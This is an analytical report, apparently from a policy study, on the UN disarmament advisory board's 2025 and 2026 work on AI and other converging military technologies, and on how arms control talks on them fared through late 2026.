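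AI has advanced faster than several of these experts expected. In July 2025, Vestergaard wrote that agentic AI (systems that set and pursue goals by themselves) might be a decade away, and AGI probably further off. By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents to the public, and the best agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, and the Board did not define it, but a plan to address the subject at some point before 2045 now looks much too slow.

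### Technology as an aid to verification

The Board gave almost as much attention to benefits as to dangers. Many concerned health, farming and disaster relief, but several bore directly on arms control:

- AI could search satellite images for signs that a state was breaking a nuclear agreement. Because many such images are public, civil society groups could do some of this monitoring themselves.
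- Digital inventories could help governments to track weapons in storage and notice thefts. AI could analyse the records, and blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter secretly, could protect them.
- Robots could clear landmines and unexploded bombs after a war.

According to the technology reports, AI could also strengthen the chemical forensics that investigators use, and networks of radars and telescopes that track objects in space could help monitor a future agreement on space weapons.

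Nearly all of these gains concern missiles, stockpiles and satellites rather than software. New technology may therefore strengthen older treaties without making AI much easier to control.

These gains also bring risks. Inspectors can use satellite images of mobile missile launchers to confirm that a state is keeping to a limit, but an enemy can use the same images to target the launchers. Ellison and colleagues list better detection as a danger because it threatens a state's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Vestergaard warns that AI could also be used to falsify the data nuclear inspectors rely on. She expects "trust but verify" to give way to "verify then trust", with inspectors authenticating data before drawing conclusions from it.

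### Convergence in the 2024 and 2025 technology reports

The United Nations technology report for 2024 has a chapter on convergence that covers five combinations. Three match the Board's: AI with autonomy, AI with the life sciences, and AI and ICT with nuclear weapons. The others are ICT with AI and quantum technology, and the life sciences with ICT. The chapter has no section on outer space.

The Secretary-General's wording on nuclear weapons is nearly the same as that of the Board's report, which came out a day later. Both documents describe "destabilizing conditions" in which states feel compelled to use nuclear weapons first. The Board traced this pressure to the combination of AI and nuclear weapons in general, while the Secretary-General traced it to fears, during an armed conflict, that an enemy was interfering with a state's nuclear systems. His explanation is more convincing because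 it supplies a motive. Leaders who think they are about to lose their weapons have a reason to fire them, apart from any mistakes they might make when they have little time.

The 2025 edition replaces the chapter on convergence with one on international cooperation. Other chapters keep some of the material, including passages on AI in biology, chemistry and electronic warfare, but the discussion of AI in nuclear command and control is gone. The edition came out in the same month that the Board called the convergence of new technology with nuclear weapons a source of immediate concern, yet it contains little about this combination, the one that worried the Board most. The Secretary-General acknowledged in his conclusions that states had given less attention to convergence than to individual technologies.

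### The Hague Centre's assessment

The study by Ellison and colleagues partly checks the Board's views from outside the UN. It deals with nuclear stability, so it cannot be used to test what the Board said about the life sciences. Ellison and colleagues consider the debate on new technologies and nuclear weapons "often both alarmist and unspecific". In several discussions, senior US officials could not name a single Chinese military AI programme that explained their fears about stability. But the researchers also conclude that some dangers are real, especially interference with early-warning satellites and with nuclear command and control.

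For the study, 25 experts were asked to rate five technologies from 1 to 5 for their impact on strategic stability through eight military tasks. The table shows the percentage who gave a rating of 4 or 5.

| Task | Hypersonic weapons | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 24 | 14 | 62 | 24 |
| Surprise attack without warning | 56 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 19 |
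| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16 | 52 | 5 | 81 | 66 |
| Deception | 4 | 52 | 19 | 38 | 52 |
| Disrupting communications | 24 | 81 | 38 | 85 | 42 |
| Delegating launch authority | 0 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 42 |
| Concealing forces | 4 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 28 |
| Protecting forces | 20 | 23 | 33 | 47 | 19 |

The results support the Board's concern about space and about the information that reaches nuclear decision-makers, but they give less support to its focus on AI. Only about a quarter of the experts thought AI would matter greatly in a first strike. Hypersonic weapons, which the Board left off its list, scored highest for that scenario.

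The survey has limits. With only 25 respondents, each person's answer accounts for four percentage points. The experts rated each technology separately, although the Board's argument was about combinations. They also answered before the rapid advances in AI of 2025 and 2026, and might rate AI higher today. Like the Board's study, the survey records what specialists believe, and no war has yet shown whether they are right.

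## Whether existing arms control tools are enough: recommendations and results, 2025 to 2026

The Board ended its study of converging technologies in June 2025 with 17 recommendations. It addressed 14 of them to member states and three to the Secretary-General, so most of the advice is for governments to carry out.

### The 2025 recommendations

The United Nations report for 2025 groups the recommendations into five "pathways":

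- International law: states should apply existing law to new technologies from development to disposal, and consider new rules where they find gaps.
- Assessment: states should agree on how to categorise risks, and invest in technology that helps with verification.
- Existing forums: states should use the bodies they already have to discuss military AI and convergence.
- Preparedness: states should exchange information, fund training and pay for a UNIDIR database of good practices.
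- Participation: governments and the UN should involve companies, scientists and civil society.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires only the protocol's parties to review new weapons. The Board wants every member state to conduct reviews, and encourages governments to share their methods. Reviews suit software better than international inspections do, because a government can test its own system without showing it to a rival. But if engineers update a system after its review, it may behave differently from the version the lawyers approved.

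The Board also suggested that states consider the general-purpose criterion when they legislate against malicious use. A law based on this criterion could forbid designing toxins for hostile purposes, whatever software was used. The advice covers only national measures, and the Board did not propose an international ban on the same principle.

The Board listed several possible responses to gaps in existing law, from best practices to binding treaties. One was a framework treaty modelled on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which states could add a protocol whenever they agreed about a particular technology. This would suit a fast-moving field, but states would still have to negotiate each protocol separately. They could also ask the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, whether new rules are necessary.

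The Board wanted the First Committee to hold structured discussions of military AI, and the Disarmament Commission to develop guiding principles on new technologies and their convergence. It asked the Secretary-General to arrange regular meetings between the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies that serve different disarmament forums. It also encouraged him to consider a high-level summit before 2030, on the sidelines of the General Assembly, about military uses of new technology.

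### What the Board left open

The Board considered a permanent UN body to monitor scientific developments that affect security, but decided it needed more discussion. Such a body could look for dangerous combinations that separate forums miss, but it would need money and a mandate from states that disagree about how much the UN should do in this field. UNIDIR has since launched a Science and Technology Watchtower, which may do some of the same work, but it is a project rather than a permanent UN body, and UNIDIR relies on voluntary donors.

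According to the United Nations report for 2024, Board members discussed a long-term global compact on emerging technologies, a joint statement by the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a matrix for deciding which technologies to monitor, regulate or prohibit. In its 2025 recommendations, the Board included neither the compact nor the joint statement, and asked only for "common understandings" on categories of risk.

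A bigger omission is that none of the 17 recommendations mentions nuclear weapons, although the Board considered their combination with AI and ICT the most urgent. The report says that human control over nuclear decisions is essential, but it does not ask nuclear-armed states to take any particular step. The recommendations also omit quantum technology and AGI.

### Existing law, new treaties or voluntary measures

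In a presentation that appears in the United Nations report for 2026, Board member Thompson Chengeta said that most states favour new agreements on AI and cyberspace to fill gaps in the law, while others think existing law is enough if states apply it properly.

The argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies to every weapon, so nobody has to wait for a new treaty to enter into force. An army that uses AI to choose targets, for example, must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. Several Board members argued in 2026 that the main problem was poor compliance and enforcement, which a new treaty would not necessarily fix. Chengeta considered compliance the most immediate confidence-building measure because it shows other states that a government can be trusted.

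This argument is weaker for dangers that can arise without anyone breaking the law. A government that mistakes a faulty AI warning for an attack may be acting in good faith, and so may a laboratory that loses control of a mirror organism.

Supporters of new binding rules can point to such cases. They can also argue that general principles leave too much to interpretation. Many governments say that people should control the use of force, for example, but they have not agreed on what that control requires. A treaty could settle the question and would also bind later governments. To argue for acting early, supporters can cite Jina Kim, a South Korean academic who told the Board in 2024, while serving on it, that states generally resist arms control when a weapon is widely deployed, strategically valuable or uniquely effective.

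Kim proposed two tests for arms control on AI. A limit is desirable to a state if others will show the same restraint and accepting it will not leave the state vulnerable. It is feasible if the rule is clear and states are able to carry it out.

Autonomous weapons do badly on both tests. The states with the most advanced programmes have the most to lose from a limit. They would also struggle to check whether a rival's drone needed a human operator, since the difference may lie entirely in its software. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would be just as hard to verify, but it looks more desirable because an accidental nuclear war would be disastrous for every side.

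Because of these obstacles, Kim deliberately kept some of the proposed steps small: shared definitions, principles of responsible behaviour, unilateral declarations and non-binding commitments among like-minded states. The best argument for voluntary measures is that they can work between governments that distrust each other. A hotline, for example, is useful to enemies and does not require either side to let inspectors into its bases.

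Even these measures require some cooperation. Mely Caballero-Anthony, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the Board that states need confidence-building most when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to take part. Chengeta warned that minor technical gestures cannot restore trust that a state has lost over fundamental legal matters. Rivals can sometimes accept more than a voluntary promise, and the Board cited the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan that prohibits attacks on each other's nuclear installations.

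Nicholas Ritchie, a professor at the University of York who joined the Board after the 2025 report, questioned regulating one weapon at a time. He argued that the main risks now come from "sociotechnical systems", in which machines, organisations and people depend on one another. A false nuclear alarm, for example, might involve a jammed satellite, software trained on bad data and an officer with too little time to check. A treaty that addressed only one of these problems would leave the others in place.

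Ritchie therefore called for "constellations" of complementary measures. To prevent the false alarm, states might agree not to interfere with early-warning satellites, test their software to a common standard and keep a crisis line open. This is a persuasive reason to combine law, treaties and voluntary steps. But a whole system is much harder to define than a missile, so agreements about systems would probably do worse on Kim's feasibility test.

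### The 2026 report on confidence-building

The Board adopted much of Ritchie's approach in its interim report of July 2026. The Secretary-General had asked it to study how confidence-building measures could restore trust and reduce near-term risks. The Board observed that new technologies can speed up decisions, make verification harder and depend on systems that civilians use everywhere. It concluded that "traditional arms control approaches may be insufficient".

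The Board found that many core disarmament treaties still worked, as did practical arrangements such as crisis lines and launch notifications. It wanted new measures to complement these tools rather than replace them, and expected measures for emerging technologies to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term.

Some of the Board's suggestions adapt familiar tools. States could publish voluntary declarations about their systems, notify one another of incidents and agree on common terms. If an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake, for example, the state operating it could tell the neighbouring government that nobody had ordered an attack. For military AI, the Board also suggested information-sharing, common testing standards, regular dialogues and help for states with less technical capacity.

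The Board also identified several difficulties with applying such measures to AI:

- Scope: states would have to decide whether to address safety, such as a system that malfunctions, or security, such as a rival's hostile use of one, or both.
- Participants: private companies lead much of the development, but governments designed most existing measures for dealings between states.
- Purpose: states have not settled which outcomes the measures should prevent.
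- Capacity: poorer states may be unable to carry out technical measures, which could create a two-tier system.

The Board found that countries tend to stop taking part in stand-alone measures, and cited uneven participation in the UN's reporting system for military spending. Measures attached to a treaty last better, but they weaken if states abandon the treaty. A voluntary scheme for military AI would have no treaty behind it at first, so countries might stop taking part in it too.

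Measures for outer space may be easier to design because states can observe some of each other's behaviour there. Peter Martinez of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, recommended advance notice of launches, openness about satellite manoeuvres and ways for states to consult each other. If operators announced when their repair satellites would approach other satellites, an unannounced approach would stand out.

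The 2026 report also gives nuclear danger more prominence than the 2025 recommendations did. Avoiding nuclear escalation is one of its five areas of focus, and the Board called for more crisis-proof communication lines and closer contact between technical staff and decision-makers. The Board will work on detailed recommendations in Geneva from 13 to 15 January 2027 and complete its final report in June.

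### The Disarmament Commission's 2026 session

The Board had chosen the Disarmament Commission (UNDC) as the forum for guiding principles. The Commission had put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024–2026 and was due to agree on recommendations in 2026. In 2025 its working group met informally seven times and heard experts discuss the Secretary-General's technology report, according to the UN (2025). The group's chair wrote an informal record, the UNDC's *Chair's summary* (2025), to help states reach agreement.

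The final round never began because the UN Disarmament Commission suspended its opening meeting on 6 April 2026, after the United States objected to the agenda (Flatoff, 2026, *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*). The United States said the Commission was the wrong forum for emerging technologies and accused the UN of seeking "centralized governance". It had raised no apparent objection the year before. Germany and Russia expressed regret.

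The Commission continued informally, but could not adopt an agenda or complete its three-year cycle. Three days later, Adedeji Ebo, the deputy head of UNODA, called this "a tangible loss" in his *Opening Statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2026). The dispute also ended the Commission's formal work on nuclear disarmament for the year, because both subjects were on the same agenda.

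The Commission's recommendations failed even though they would not have bound anyone. This is a warning for supporters of voluntary measures, because a government that objects to the forum can block non-binding principles as easily as a treaty.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States made more progress on autonomous weapons. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The report contained elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. The General Assembly's First Committee then took up its own resolution on the subject, which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

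The Convention's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the Convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

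Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account of motives may be one-sided, but he traces the wording closely:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
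3. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, because the Convention is itself a framework treaty.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised a treaty.
5. By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

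States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might see the glass as half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

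The agreement gives diplomats a text to work on and a date. But Russia and the United States can still block binding rules in 2028, and the week's events give little reason to expect that they will not. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the Convention, where a majority could go ahead without the objectors, but the resulting treaty might not bind the states with the most advanced weapons.

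### Where the other talks stand

The table compares the five technologies. Talks on each move at a different pace, so the last column dates the stage it describes.

| Technology | Main instrument | Chief gap | State of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Voluntary UN norms and a directory of contact points | No treaty limits on states' cyber operations | New permanent UN mechanism held its organisational session around the start of April 2026 |
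| AI | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for autonomous weapons | No binding rules made specifically for targeting advice or nuclear decisions | November 2026: states agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028, legal status open |
| Synthetic biology | Biological Weapons Convention | No verification body; poor fit with accidents in peaceful research | Working group on strengthening the Convention was assessing new science in 2025 |
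| Outer space | Outer Space Treaty | No general ban on jamming or on satellites that could damage others | UN working group, due to run until 2028, was holding discussions in April 2026 |
| Hypersonic weapons | Hague Code of Conduct | Voluntary, and written for ballistic missiles | New START expired in February 2026 with no successor |

The steadiest talks are on cyber operations and outer space. In April 2026, Ebo described engagement on both as robust, unlike that on technologies that still had no dedicated forum in the UN. A regular forum is useful, but by then neither the new ICT mechanism's organisational session nor the space discussions had produced a new limit on what states may do.

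In biology, the Board praised the working group as a promising model because it looks at new science within an existing treaty. Money is a problem there too. After funding fell in 2025, UNIDIR had to return almost $1.4 million to a donor to its database of how countries carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. This suggests that the broader database of good practices the Board wants UNIDIR to build may also be hard to fund.

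The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their four-week review conference in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* lists the destabilising effects of AI among the threats facing the parties.

Countries also disagree about the UN's role in AI outside disarmament. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union had objected. The vote suggests that any larger UN role in military AI would also meet opposition.

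### What followed the advice and what it caused

Much of this activity fits the Board's advice, but most of it began before the Board gave that advice. The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. The space working group and the Disarmament Commission's item on emerging technologies were already under way when the Board reported in July 2025. States had also asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI before the Board recommended that the First Committee build on that report.

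Accounts of the main decisions also do not credit the Board with any role. Flatoff does not mention it when explaining the Disarmament Commission's failure, and neither ABC News nor Løvold mentions it when reporting on the review conference. Even Ebo, a UN disarmament official, cited the Secretary-General's technology report on convergence but not the Board's study. The Board may have influenced governments privately, but these sources contain no sign of it.

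The summit the Board proposed had not taken place by early December 2026, although the Board's deadline is still years away. The Security Council held a high-level debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change on 24 November, but this does not amount to the proposed summit. At the debate, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, called for human control over the conduct of hostilities.

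The Board can more plausibly claim to have influenced its own programme. In 2025 it asked the Secretary-General to assign it the military uses of new technology again, and the 2026–2027 study includes them. But the Secretary-General chose confidence-building as the theme, which was not among the five topics the Board had suggested for its next work. Those topics included existing treaties, non-state actors and compliance.
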